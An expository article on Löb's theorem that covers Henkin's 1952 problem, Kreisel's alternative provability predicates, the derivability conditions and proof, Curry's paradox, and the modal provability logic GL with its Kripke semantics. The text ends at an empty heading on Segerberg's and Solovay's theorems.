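# Löb's theorem and the provability logic GL

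## Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic on what a formal theory of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that such a theory proves "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it also proves S, even though anyone who accepts the theory's axioms will accept that whatever follows from them is true. The theorem can be written as an axiom about an operator □, read "it is provable that". This yields a modal logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb, which describes what arithmetic can prove about its own provability. Writers on AI alignment cite the theorem as an obstacle for systems that reason by proof about their successors.

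In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked, in effect, whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem began as the answer to this question, though the first reply Henkin received was that it depends. Both the question and that reply use methods that Kurt Gödel developed in 1931.

### Proof, truth and Gödel numbers

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (the next number), addition, multiplication and equality, along with the usual logical symbols. PA has a few axioms for how these operations behave, plus an induction axiom for every formula φ(x). The induction axiom for φ states that if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but an algorithm can check whether a given string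 of symbols is one of them.

A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. The statement PA ⊢ φ means that some proof in PA ends with φ. It is a statement about PA, not a formula of PA. PA refutes φ if PA ⊢ ¬φ, and φ is independent of PA if PA neither proves nor refutes it.

An arithmetical sentence is true if it holds of the actual natural numbers, whether or not anyone can derive it from axioms. PA's axioms are true and its rules lead from truths only to truths, so PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. By encoding statements about proofs as statements about numbers, Gödel showed that some true arithmetical sentences are not provable in PA.

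The first step is to code formulas and proofs as numbers. We assign a number to each symbol of the language, then use elementary number theory to encode any finite sequence of numbers as a single number. A formula is a sequence of symbols and a proof is a sequence of formulas, so each formula and each proof gets its own number, called its Gödel number. We write ⌜φ⌝ for the Gödel number of φ. Many codings work, provided a machine can convert expressions to their numbers and back.

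The relation "x codes a PA proof of the formula with Gödel number y" can be checked mechanically. One decodes x into a list of lines, checks that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and compares the last line with the formula that y codes. Each of these steps is a computation on numbers, and the language of arithmetic can describe computations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, there is therefore an arithmetical formula, Proof(x, y), such that for any two particular numbers, PA proves the formula if the relation holds between them and refutes it if it does not.

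Let Pr(y), the standard provability predicate, be the formula ∃x Proof(x, y), and let □φ stand for Pr(⌜φ⌝), the arithmetical sentence stating that some number codes a PA proof of φ. If PA ⊢ φ, then a specific number codes the proof, PA verifies this by calculation, and so PA ⊢ □φ. Conversely, if PA ⊢ □φ, then □φ is true because PA is sound, so φ has a PA proof. Hence PA ⊢ □φ exactly when PA ⊢ φ. However, if PA does not prove φ, it does not follow that PA ⊢ ¬□φ. The sentence ¬□φ is a claim about infinitely many numbers, so checking them one by one cannot prove it.

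### The diagonal lemma and Gödel's sentence

The remaining tool is the diagonal lemma, which Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, credit Rudolf Carnap with isolating in 1934. For any property C expressible in arithmetic, there is a sentence D for which

PA ⊢ D ↔ C(⌜D⌝).

The proof needs only substitution. Let sub(m, n) be the Gödel number of the formula obtained by taking the formula with number m and putting the numeral for n in place of its free variable. This is a mechanical operation on numbers, so arithmetic can express it, and for ease of reading suppose that the language has a symbol for it. Let B(x) be the formula C(sub(x, x)), and let k be the Gödel number of B(x). Now put k into B itself, and call the result D:

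D is B(k), which is C(sub(k, k)).

By definition, sub(k, k) is the number of the formula obtained by putting k into the formula with number k. The formula with number k is B(x), and putting k into it gives D, so sub(k, k) is the Gödel number of D. PA proves this equation by calculation, and the equivalence follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the same argument without the extra symbol. D contains the term sub(k, k), whose value is D's own number.

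Taking C to be unprovability gives Gödel's sentence γ, for which PA ⊢ γ ↔ ¬□γ. Suppose PA proved γ. Then PA would prove □γ, because it can verify the proof by computation, and it would also prove ¬□γ, by the equivalence. PA is consistent, so it does not prove γ. Therefore ¬□γ is true, and so is γ. Since PA is sound, it does not refute γ either. Some true arithmetical sentences are thus independent of PA, which is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for PA.

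People often gloss γ as "I am not provable", which is helpful but suggests more than the lemma supplies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that PA proves only that γ and ¬□γ have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. Lajevardi and Salehi warn that in an unsound theory, a sentence can ascribe a property to itself, have that property, and still be false. Let T be a consistent theory that proves some false sentence φ, and let Δ be any expressible property. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to "φ if and only if Δ holds of ψ". Since T proves φ, it also proves ψ ↔ Δ(⌜ψ⌝), so by the usual standard ψ ascribes Δ to itself. But φ is false, so ψ is true exactly when Δ does not hold of it. Lajevardi and Salehi show that if T contains PA and Δ is provability in T, then ψ ascribes provability to itself and is provable, but is false. This cannot happen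 in PA, but only because PA is sound.

### The problem as Henkin posed it

Henkin's question appeared in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in June 1952. He let Σ be "any standard formal system adequate for recursive number theory"; PA is one example. He observed that one can construct a formula that has a certain Gödel number q and "expresses the proposition that the formula with Gödel number q is provable". He then asked, "Is this formula provable or independent in Σ?"

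In present-day notation, the formula is a sentence η for which PA ⊢ η ↔ □η, called a Henkin sentence. Gödel's argument does not settle whether PA proves η. If PA proves η, then it also proves □η, as the equivalence requires, and η is true. If PA does not prove η, then □η is false, so η is also false and PA ought not to prove it. Neither case leads to a contradiction by this reasoning. Similarly, in ordinary language, "this sentence is true" can be called true or false without contradiction. Whether PA proves η does have a definite answer, though, since either some finite list of formulas is a proof of η or none is.

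Henkin offered two options and left out a third, that PA might refute η. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, suggest why. If PA refuted η, it would prove ¬□η, the statement that PA does not prove η. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA would thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

The modern paraphrase of Henkin's question, "Is the sentence that says of itself that it is provable in fact provable?", differs slightly from what he wrote. Halbach and Visser observe that he did not use the notion of self-reference, although Gödel had already described his own sentence as one that states its own unprovability. Henkin also did not ask about every sentence η for which PA ⊢ η ↔ □η. Every theorem of PA meets this condition trivially. For example, PA proves 0 = 0, so it also proves □(0 = 0), and therefore that the two are equivalent,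 but nobody would say that 0 = 0 asserts its own provability. Henkin's question depends on what "expresses" means, and the first reply focused on that word.

### Kreisel's two predicates

Georg Kreisel answered in 1953 that the result depends on the formula chosen to express provability. He proposed that a formula P(x) expresses provability in PA if, for every sentence φ, PA ⊢ P(⌜φ⌝) exactly when PA ⊢ φ. The standard predicate Pr meets this condition, as shown above. Kreisel found two other formulas that meet it, one with a provable Henkin sentence and one with a refutable one. The simpler versions below are due to Henkin, who, according to Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, refereed Kreisel's paper.

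For the provable case, apply the diagonal construction to the formula "x = x or Pr(x)". It yields a term t whose value is the Gödel number of the sentence

t = t ∨ Pr(t).

Now define a new predicate, "x = t or x is provable":

P₁(x) is the formula x = t ∨ Pr(x).

Substituting t for x gives the sentence above. So P₁(t) ascribes P₁ to the sentence with number t, which is P₁(t) itself. P₁(t) is immediately provable, because t = t is a truth of logic.

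P₁ meets Kreisel's criterion. For any sentence φ other than P₁(t), PA proves that the Gödel number of φ differs from t, so the clause "x = t" drops out and P₁(⌜φ⌝) is equivalent in PA to □φ. PA proves □φ exactly when it proves φ, as the criterion requires. The criterion also holds for P₁(t), because PA proves both that sentence and the statement that P₁ holds of it. P₁ therefore holds of exactly the theorems of PA, even though its definition explicitly adds P₁(t).

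The refutable case reverses the trick. Let u be a term whose value is the Gödel number of

u ≠ u ∧ Pr(u),

and define "x ≠ u and x is provable":

P₂(x) is the formula x ≠ u ∧ Pr(x).

Then P₂(u) is the sentence just displayed. It ascribes P₂ to itself, and PA refutes it because u ≠ u is logically false. For every other sentence φ, PA proves ⌜φ⌝ ≠ u, so P₂(⌜φ⌝) is again equivalent to □φ and the criterion holds. The remaining case is P₂(u), the one sentence that P₂ excludes by definition. PA refutes both P₂(u) and P₂(⌜P₂(u)⌝), since they are the same sentence up to the provable equation u = ⌜P₂(u)⌝. Being consistent, PA therefore proves neither, so the criterion holds in this case too.

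So two formulas that single out the same sentences give opposite answers to Henkin's question. Kreisel somewhat hastily attributed the difference to the predicate alone. Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, applies the ordinary diagonal construction to P₂ and obtains a different term, v, and a different sentence, P₂(v), which also ascribes P₂ to itself. PA proves v ≠ u, so P₂(v) is equivalent to Pr(v). That makes P₂(v) a Henkin sentence for the standard predicate, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. Since PA refutes one sentence that ascribes P₂ to itself and proves another, the answer also depends on how the sentence is built. Kreisel's conclusion still holds in a modified form. Halbach reports a predicate found by Albert Visser that meets the criterion and whose ordinary diagonal sentence is refutable, and another, found by Picollo, whose ordinary diagonal sentence is independent.

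### What it takes to express provability

In a 1954 review of Kreisel's paper, quoted by Halbach and Visser, Henkin objected that P₁ expresses the proposition that a formula is provable or is equal to a certain number, which is "a different proposition even though it has the same extension". The extension of a predicate is the set of things it is true of. "Even prime" and "equal to 2" have the same extension but different meanings. Kreisel's criterion depends only on the extension. The direct way to express provability, Henkin wrote, is the formula stating that a proof exists, ∃x Proof(x, y), and Kreisel's methods gave no indication of what happens with this formula.

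There is good evidence that he was right to want more than extension, since what a theory can prove about its own provability depends on how the formula describes the proofs. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a predicate that holds of a sentence when the sentence has a proof and its negation has no proof with a smaller number. Since PA is consistent, Rosser's predicate is true of exactly the sentences that PA proves. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that PA proves "PA is consistent" when it is written with Rosser's predicate and does not prove it when it is written with the standard provability predicate.

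Henkin hoped for an axiomatic account of what a formula expresses, but Halbach and Visser remark that it never came. They also explain why Löb could do without one. Kreisel's "it depends" requires a sufficient condition for expressing provability, because a formula that passes his test but doesn't express provability is no use as an example. A proof that Henkin's sentence is always provable requires only necessary conditions, properties that every acceptable provability predicate has, even if some unacceptable formulas have them too. P₂ lacks one of the properties that Löb used, the one that carries provability from an implication and its antecedent to its consequent.

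Kreisel later changed his position. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, recounts that Kreisel came to hold that a formula is a sensible provability predicate for a theory only if the theory can prove basic facts of this sort about the formula. Visser speculates that Kreisel changed his mind because he regretted the 1953 paper. He also thinks the new standard goes too far. On Kreisel's view, a sentence could express consistency in PA but not in a much weaker theory that cannot prove the basic facts. Visser asks why the meaning of a formula should depend on the theory in which one tries to prove it. When mathematicians ask whether a theorem proved with the axiom of choice can also be proved without it, it would be silly to answer that the theorem means something else without the axiom.

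The philosophical question is still open, but Löb settled the question about Henkin's own formula in *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin*. He began from the gap noted in the review. Kreisel had not determined whether the sentence built from the standard provability predicate is provable, and Löb proved that it is.

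## The derivability conditions and the proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's proof uses very little about the standard provability predicate. Apart from the diagonal lemma, it needs three properties, which logicians now call the derivability conditions. For all sentences φ and ψ:

- If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ (necessitation).
- PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) (distribution).
- PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. PA proves that if an implication and its antecedent are provable, so is the consequent. PA also proves that if a sentence is provable, then its provability is itself provable.

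### Why PA meets the conditions

Necessitation holds because PA can verify any particular proof by calculation. But the rule applies only to theorems, and PA does not prove φ → □φ for every φ. Gödel's sentence γ is a counterexample. PA proves γ → ¬□γ, so if it also proved γ → □γ, it would prove ¬γ, which it does not.

For distribution, we write a proof of φ → ψ, then a proof of φ, and then ψ, which follows by modus ponens. The corresponding operation on Gödel numbers is simple, and PA can prove that it always turns the codes of two such proofs into the code of a proof of ψ.

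The condition □φ → □□φ is the hardest to prove. It resembles necessitation, but necessitation starts from an actual proof, coded by a specific number on which PA can calculate. Here □φ is only an assumption, so PA has to prove, for an unspecified x, that if x codes a proof of φ, then some other number codes a proof of that fact. In effect, PA must prove that every successful proof check can be written out as a proof in PA. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates the proof at "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering" and omits it.

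The usual proof goes through a more general fact, that PA ⊢ σ → □σ for every Σ₁ sentence σ. A Σ₁ sentence states that some number has a property that a computation can check; □φ is one example. Paulson (2021), in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, explains that this claim is not general enough to prove by induction on the construction of σ. The sentence ∃x A(x) is built from A(x), which has a free variable, so the induction must also cover formulas with free variables. The claim then becomes that for every n, if A(n) holds, PA proves the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for n into A. The sentence inside the box now varies with n, so PA must prove facts about substitution for all n at once.

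Paulson used the proof assistant Isabelle to check both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, working in a theory of finite sets equivalent in strength to PA. His was the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem. The two proofs take just under 12,400 lines, and over 2,800 of these establish that the formulas describing syntax behave properly when they contain variables. He began the project after a logician suggested that nobody had proved the second theorem rigorously, and by the end he sympathised with that view.

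### From Hilbert and Bernays to Löb

Gödel only sketched a proof of the second incompleteness theorem in 1931, and he never published the detailed version he had promised. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, in the second volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik*. To do so, they set out properties that a provability predicate should have. Löb took four conditions from their book and added a fifth. In present-day notation, his list reads:

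| Löb's number | Condition |
|---|---|
| I | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) is a theorem. |
| II | If ψ is derivable from φ, then □φ → □ψ is a theorem. |
| III | For every recursive term f, f(x) = 0 → □(f(x) = 0) is a theorem. |
| IV | If φ is a theorem, so is □φ. |
| V | □φ → □□φ is a theorem. |

In condition III, the box applies to the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for x into the formula. The modern conditions are I, IV and V. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* credits Löb's paper with three conditions, but the paper has all five, because Löb used II and III to prove V.

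His argument defines f(x) as 0 if x codes a proof of φ, and 1 otherwise, so that □φ amounts to ∃x f(x) = 0. By III, if f(x) = 0 for some x, then the equation f(x) = 0 is provable for that x. The equation logically implies ∃x f(x) = 0, so by II, if the equation is provable, so is ∃x f(x) = 0. Together, these steps show that PA proves that if ∃x f(x) = 0, then ∃x f(x) = 0 is provable, which is □φ → □□φ. Most of the work is therefore in proving condition III, which Hilbert and Bernays had already done.

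Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, compares Löb's conditions with the three that Hilbert and Bernays used for the second incompleteness theorem, namely II, III and a condition on substituting numerals for variables. Neither set implies the other. Visser (2018), in *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb*, considers Löb's conditions the better analysis of that theorem's proof. Löb's conditions also hold for the standard provability predicate in some very weak theories of arithmetic where it is unknown whether σ → □σ holds for every Σ₁ sentence σ.

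### The proof

Löb's theorem states that if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. To prove it, suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ and apply the diagonal lemma to the formula Pr(x) → φ. This gives a sentence λ provably equivalent to "if λ is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of the following lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ ↔ (□λ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | λ → (□λ → φ) | from 1 |
| 3 | □(λ → (□λ → φ)) | necessitation, from 2 |
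| 4 | □λ → □(□λ → φ) | distribution, from 3 |
| 5 | □(□λ → φ) → (□□λ → □φ) | distribution |
| 6 | □λ → (□□λ → □φ) | from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □λ → □□λ | the condition □φ → □□φ, applied to λ |
| 8 | □λ → □φ | from 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □φ → φ | the hypothesis of the theorem |
| 10 | □λ → φ | from 8 and 9 |
| 11 | λ | from 1 and 10 |
| 12 | □λ | necessitation, from 11 |
| 13 | φ | from 10 and 12 |

Line 8 is easier to follow in Löb's order. He first argued from outside the theory. Suppose PA proves λ. Then it proves □λ by necessitation. It also proves □λ → φ, which is equivalent to λ, so it proves φ by modus ponens. Löb then observed that this argument can be formalized within the theory, which gives □λ → □φ. In the formalized version, □λ → □□λ replaces necessitation, and distribution replaces modus ponens.

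The first eight lines hold for any φ. The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 9, to get from "if λ is provable, then φ is provable" to "if λ is provable, then φ". By line 1, the latter is equivalent to λ, so PA proves λ, and φ follows.

### The answer to Henkin

If η is a Henkin sentence, then PA ⊢ η ↔ □η. In particular, PA ⊢ □η → η, so by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ η. Every Henkin sentence is therefore provable, and hence true.

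The argument uses only one direction of the equivalence. Any sentence that meets Henkin's description and is built from the standard predicate satisfies the equivalence, so the argument applies however η was constructed and whether or not it refers to itself.

Löb presented the result at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam in 1954. An earlier version of his paper dealt only with Henkin's problem, and a footnote credits the referee with suggesting the more general theorem, which the same method proves. Halbach and Visser report that when Visser asked Kreisel who the referee was, Kreisel said it must have been Henkin, and Henkin later confirmed this.

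### What PA proves about its own soundness

The soundness statement for φ is the sentence □φ → φ. All soundness statements are true because PA is sound, but PA does not prove all of them. By Löb's theorem, it proves the soundness statement for φ only if it proves φ. The converse is trivial, since any theory that proves φ also proves "if X, then φ" for every X.

If PA proves φ, as it does when φ is 0 = 0, then PA also proves the soundness statement, without needing the hypothesis □φ. If PA refutes φ, as it does when φ is 0 ≠ 0, then the soundness statement is equivalent in PA to ¬□φ, the claim that φ has no proof. This claim is true, but PA does not prove it.

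The remaining case is that φ is independent of PA. Gödel's sentence γ is an example for which one can check the result directly. Since γ is equivalent to ¬□γ, the soundness statement □γ → γ is equivalent to □γ → ¬□γ, hence to ¬□γ, and hence to γ. PA does not prove γ, so it does not prove □γ → γ.

The negation ¬γ is also independent of PA, but it is false. Its soundness statement is true only because PA does not prove ¬γ, and PA does not prove this soundness statement either. The same is true of the soundness statements for some sentences that were not constructed to be about provability. For example, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem is a true statement about colourings of finite sets that PA does not prove, so by Löb's theorem PA does not prove "if PA proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, then the theorem is true".

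This is no reason to doubt PA's theorems. PA never refutes a soundness statement □φ → φ, because these statements are true and PA proves no falsehoods. PA also proves φ whenever it proves □φ. But unless PA proves φ, it cannot derive φ from □φ as an assumption. Someone who accepts PA can add all its soundness statements as new axioms, and the resulting theory is sound too. But the new axioms concern provability in PA, and the stronger theory has its own provability predicate, to which Löb's theorem also applies.

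### Curry's paradox

At the referee's suggestion, Löb added a version of his argument in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then if B is true, so is A, and therefore A is true. We have now shown that if B is true, so is A. This is what B states, so B is true, and hence A is true. *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses "Santa Claus exists" as its example of A.

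This is Curry's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* traces its modern forms to Haskell Curry's work of 1942 and to Löb's paper. Unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), it does not use negation, and Löb noted that it can therefore be used to test formal systems that have no symbol for "not". In 1978 Johan van Benthem remarked on a "strange anti-parallel" between Gödel, who turned a known paradox about truth into a theorem about provability, and Löb, who extracted a paradox about truth from a theorem about provability (quoted in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Curry's Paradox*).

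The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because the argument infers B from "B is true", and provability does not allow the corresponding inference in general. PA cannot always go from □λ to λ. Assuming □λ, it derives only □φ, at line 8. Deriving φ from □φ requires the soundness statement for φ, which PA proves only if φ is a theorem. If φ is 0 ≠ 0, for instance, then λ is equivalent to ¬□λ, so λ is a Gödel sentence, true but unprovable.

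The paradox cannot be recreated in PA with a truth predicate, because PA has no such predicate. Suppose there were a formula T(x) for which PA proved T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Then T would meet all three derivability conditions, and PA would also prove T(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ. By Löb's argument, PA would then prove every sentence, which is impossible because PA is consistent. This is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that truth in arithmetic cannot be defined within arithmetic.

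### Predicates that fail a condition

Löb's theorem can fail if any one of the conditions is dropped. For example, necessitation fails if □φ is read as ⌜φ⌝ ≠ ⌜φ⌝, which is false for every φ. Distribution and □φ → □□φ still hold, because PA refutes their antecedents. For the same reason, PA proves □φ → φ for every φ, but it does not prove every φ.

Kreisel's second predicate, P₂, fails distribution. It agrees with the standard predicate except that it excludes one refutable sentence, ρ. PA proves the implication 0 ≠ 0 → ρ, so it also proves that P₂ holds of this implication. If distribution held, PA would prove that if P₂ holds of 0 ≠ 0, then it holds of ρ. But PA proves that P₂ does not hold of ρ, so it would also prove that 0 ≠ 0 is not provable, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Löb's theorem also fails for P₂. PA proves "if P₂ holds of ρ, then ρ" because it refutes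 the antecedent, but it does not prove ρ, which is refutable.

Kurahashi's *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) describes a similar predicate due to Andrzej Mostowski. It holds of φ if some number codes a proof of φ and does not code a proof of 0 ≠ 0. PA proves that this predicate does not hold of 0 ≠ 0, since no number can both code a proof of that sentence and not code one. Mostowski's predicate satisfies necessitation and □φ → □□φ, but not distribution.

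Rosser's predicate is less obviously contrived. Let R(φ) mean "φ has a proof, and no proof of ¬φ has a smaller number". Suppose PA proves ¬φ, and let n be the number of such a proof. For R(φ) to hold, φ would need a proof with a number below n. PA can check each of the finitely many numbers below n and verify that none codes a proof of φ, so it proves ¬R(φ).

When φ is 0 ≠ 0, PA proves ¬R(0 ≠ 0), which is its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. But ¬R(0 ≠ 0) means only that any proof of 0 ≠ 0 comes after some proof of its negation, which could be true even of an inconsistent theory. PA also proves R(0 ≠ 0) → 0 ≠ 0 but does not prove 0 ≠ 0, so Löb's theorem fails for R.

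So no Rosser predicate can meet both distribution and □φ → □□φ. Which of them fails depends on how one numbers the proofs, since R compares their numbers. Kurahashi reviews several constructions. Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna, and separately Toshiyasu Arai, found Rosser predicates that satisfy distribution. Arai found others that satisfy □φ → □□φ, and David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found some that satisfy neither. Neither of these conditions can therefore be dropped, even when the other two derivability conditions hold. Kurahashi also constructs Rosser predicates that meet the conditions Hilbert and Bernays used. Those conditions alone do not prevent PA from proving that 0 ≠ 0 is unprovable. They prevent it only from proving a stronger consistency statement, that no formula is provable together with its negation.

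Solomon Feferman instead varied the description of the axioms. He kept the ordinary definition of a proof, but picked out the axioms with a formula that lets PA prove them consistent. The resulting provability predicate satisfies necessitation and distribution, so it must violate □φ → □□φ. The usual proof of that condition does not apply because the predicate is not a Σ₁ formula.

The three conditions are necessary for a formula to express provability, but they are not sufficient. Halbach and Visser point out that "x = x" meets them, since PA proves □φ for every φ when □φ is read as ⌜φ⌝ = ⌜φ⌝. Kreisel's criterion excludes "x = x", because PA proves that this formula holds of sentences that are not theorems, but it admits P₂, which the derivability conditions exclude. Visser gives a predicate for a weaker theory, Elementary Arithmetic, that passes both tests but is not provably equivalent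 to ordinary provability from the theory's axioms under any suitable description of those axioms.

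## The logic GL and its proof of the second incompleteness theorem

Apart from the diagonal lemma, the proof of Löb's theorem is propositional reasoning with the derivability conditions. Such reasoning can be written in the language of modal logic, which studies operators such as "necessarily". Gödel remarked in 1933 that provability can be viewed as a modal operator, but the system he used, now called S4, has □p → p as an axiom. By Löb's theorem, that axiom is wrong for provability in PA, and the correct system is GL.

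### Axioms and rules

The formulas of GL consist of variables p, q and so on, the contradiction ⊥, the conditional → and the operator □. The other connectives are abbreviations; for example, ¬A stands for A → ⊥. To read a formula in arithmetic, we choose an arithmetical sentence for each variable, take ⊥ to be 0 ≠ 0, and read □A as "PA proves A". If p stands for Gödel's sentence γ, then □p → p is the soundness statement for γ.

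GL has three kinds of axiom and two rules. Each corresponds to a fact about PA.

| In GL | Form | Fact about PA |
|---|---|---|
| Tautologies | every propositional tautology | PA proves all tautologies. |
| Distribution (K) | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | The distribution condition holds. |
| Löb's axiom | □(□A → A) → □A | PA proves Löb's theorem about itself. |
| Modus ponens | from A and A → B, infer B | PA has the same rule. |
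| Necessitation | from A, infer □A | If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. |

Without Löb's axiom, this is the basic modal logic K. As in PA, necessitation applies only to theorems.

Only the entry for Löb's axiom needs a new argument. Löb's theorem is a statement about PA, whereas the axiom corresponds to a sentence that PA itself has to prove. *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives this sentence by applying Löb's theorem to it. Let S be the sentence □(□φ → φ) → □φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S if it proves □S → S. So we assume □S and □(□φ → φ), and derive □φ within PA:

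1. □□(□φ → φ), from the second assumption and the condition □φ → □□φ.
2. □□φ, from □S and line 1 by distribution.
3. □φ, from □(□φ → φ) and line 2 by distribution.

Hence PA ⊢ □S → S, and so PA ⊢ S. Checking a GL proof line by line then shows that every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA, whichever sentences we substitute for its variables.

### Why □p → □□p need not be an axiom

The third derivability condition is missing from the list because GL proves it. The proof uses Löb's axiom with p ∧ □p for A.

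| Line | GL proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(p ∧ □p) → □p | necessitation and distribution, from p ∧ □p → p |
| 2 | p → (□(p ∧ □p) → (p ∧ □p)) | from 1 |
| 3 | □p → □(□(p ∧ □p) → (p ∧ □p)) | necessitation and distribution, from 2 |
| 4 | □(□(p ∧ □p) → (p ∧ □p)) → □(p ∧ □p) | Löb's axiom |
| 5 | □(p ∧ □p) → □□p | necessitation and distribution, from p ∧ □p → □p |
| 6 | □p → □□p | from 3, 4 and 5 |

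The derivation is short but hard to find. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, describe it as "a tedious puzzle" and add □A → □□A to their axioms. The derivation also doesn't save any work in arithmetic, because both the proof of Löb's theorem and the argument above for Löb's axiom use the third condition, which we must still prove for PA.

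### The second incompleteness theorem

Putting ⊥ for A in Löb's axiom gives

□(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥.

But □⊥ → ⊥ is just ¬□⊥, the statement that the theory is consistent. So GL proves

□¬□⊥ → □⊥.

In arithmetic, the GL theorem □¬□⊥ → □⊥ means that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent. PA proves this conditional because it proves every theorem of GL under the arithmetical interpretation. Now suppose PA ⊢ ¬□⊥. Then PA ⊢ □¬□⊥ by necessitation, so PA ⊢ □⊥, and PA is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove ¬□⊥, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for PA. Since PA is also sound, it doesn't prove the false sentence □⊥ either, so ¬□⊥ is independent of PA.

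If PA is consistent, it also cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in PA. A theory that proves ⊥ proves everything, so GL proves □⊥ → □p, and hence ¬□p → ¬□⊥. If PA proved that even one sentence is unprovable, it would therefore prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem follows in turn from the second incompleteness theorem, applied to theories of the form PA + ¬φ, which is PA with ¬φ added as an axiom. Suppose PA does not prove φ. Then PA + ¬φ is consistent, so by the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove its own consistency. PA can verify that PA + ¬φ is inconsistent exactly when PA proves φ, so the consistency of PA + ¬φ is equivalent to ¬□φ. Hence PA + ¬φ does not prove ¬□φ, and PA does not prove ¬φ → ¬□φ. This implication is equivalent to □φ → φ, the soundness statement for φ, so PA does not prove that either. This is the contrapositive of Löb's theorem.

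For each φ, this argument needs the second incompleteness theorem for a different theory, PA + ¬φ. For PA alone, the theorem gives only the case in which φ is a contradiction. The second incompleteness theorem has a proof that does not use Löb's theorem, so the argument is not circular. If φ is ⊥, the sentence λ in Löb's proof is a Gödel sentence γ, and the first eight lines show that PA ⊢ □γ → □⊥. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□γ and hence γ, but PA does not prove γ. The same reasoning works for PA + ¬φ with its own provability predicate.

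### Possible-worlds models

To show that GL does not prove a formula, one needs a structure in which all theorems of GL are true and the formula is false. Possible-worlds models, also called Kripke models, serve this purpose.

A model consists of a set of worlds, an accessibility relation between them, and a choice of which variables are true at which worlds. The formula ⊥ is false at every world, and A → B is true at a world unless A is true there and B is false. □A is true at a world w if A is true at every world accessible from w. The worlds and the accessibility relation alone form a frame. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every world for every choice of which variables are true at which worlds.

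Distribution is valid on every frame, but Löb's axiom is not. It is valid exactly on the frames that meet two conditions:

- Accessibility is transitive: if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w.
- There is no infinite ascending chain, i.e. no endless sequence of worlds each accessible from the one before.

Suppose both conditions hold, and suppose □(□p → p) is true at w but □p is false there. Then p is false at some world accessible from w. Among all such worlds, pick a world v from which none of them is accessible. There must be one, or we could build an infinite chain. By transitivity, every world accessible from v is also accessible from w, so p is true at all of them. Hence □p is true at v while p is false, so □p → p is false at v. But v is accessible from w, so □(□p → p) is false at w, which contradicts the assumption.

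Conversely, suppose there is an infinite chain starting at w. Let p be false at the worlds on the chain and true everywhere else. □p is false at each world on the chain because p is false at the next one, which is accessible. Therefore □p → p is true at every world, so □(□p → p) is true at w, but □p is false there. If instead transitivity fails, there are worlds w, v and u such that v is accessible from w, and u from v, but u is not accessible from w. Let p be false at v and u only. The formula □p → p is true at v because □p is false there, and it is true at every other world accessible from w because p is true there. So □(□p → p) is again true at w and □p is false there.

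No world in such a frame is accessible from itself, since repeating that world would give an infinite chain. Any finite transitive frame that meets this condition has no infinite chains.

Two small models illustrate how GL differs from more familiar modal logics. The first has a single world, with no worlds accessible from it, at which p is false. □p is true at that world because there is no accessible world where p is false, so □p → p is false. GL therefore does not prove □p → p.

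The second model has two worlds, a and b, and b is accessible from a.

| World | Accessible worlds | □⊥ | ¬□⊥ | □¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | false | true | false |
| b | none | true | false | true |

At a, consistency is true but not provable, just as it is for PA by the second incompleteness theorem. World b looks strange because □⊥ is true there and ⊥ is not, but the theory PA + □⊥ matches it. PA does not prove ¬□⊥, so PA + □⊥ is consistent, even though it proves that PA is inconsistent.

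### The theorems of Segerberg and Solovay

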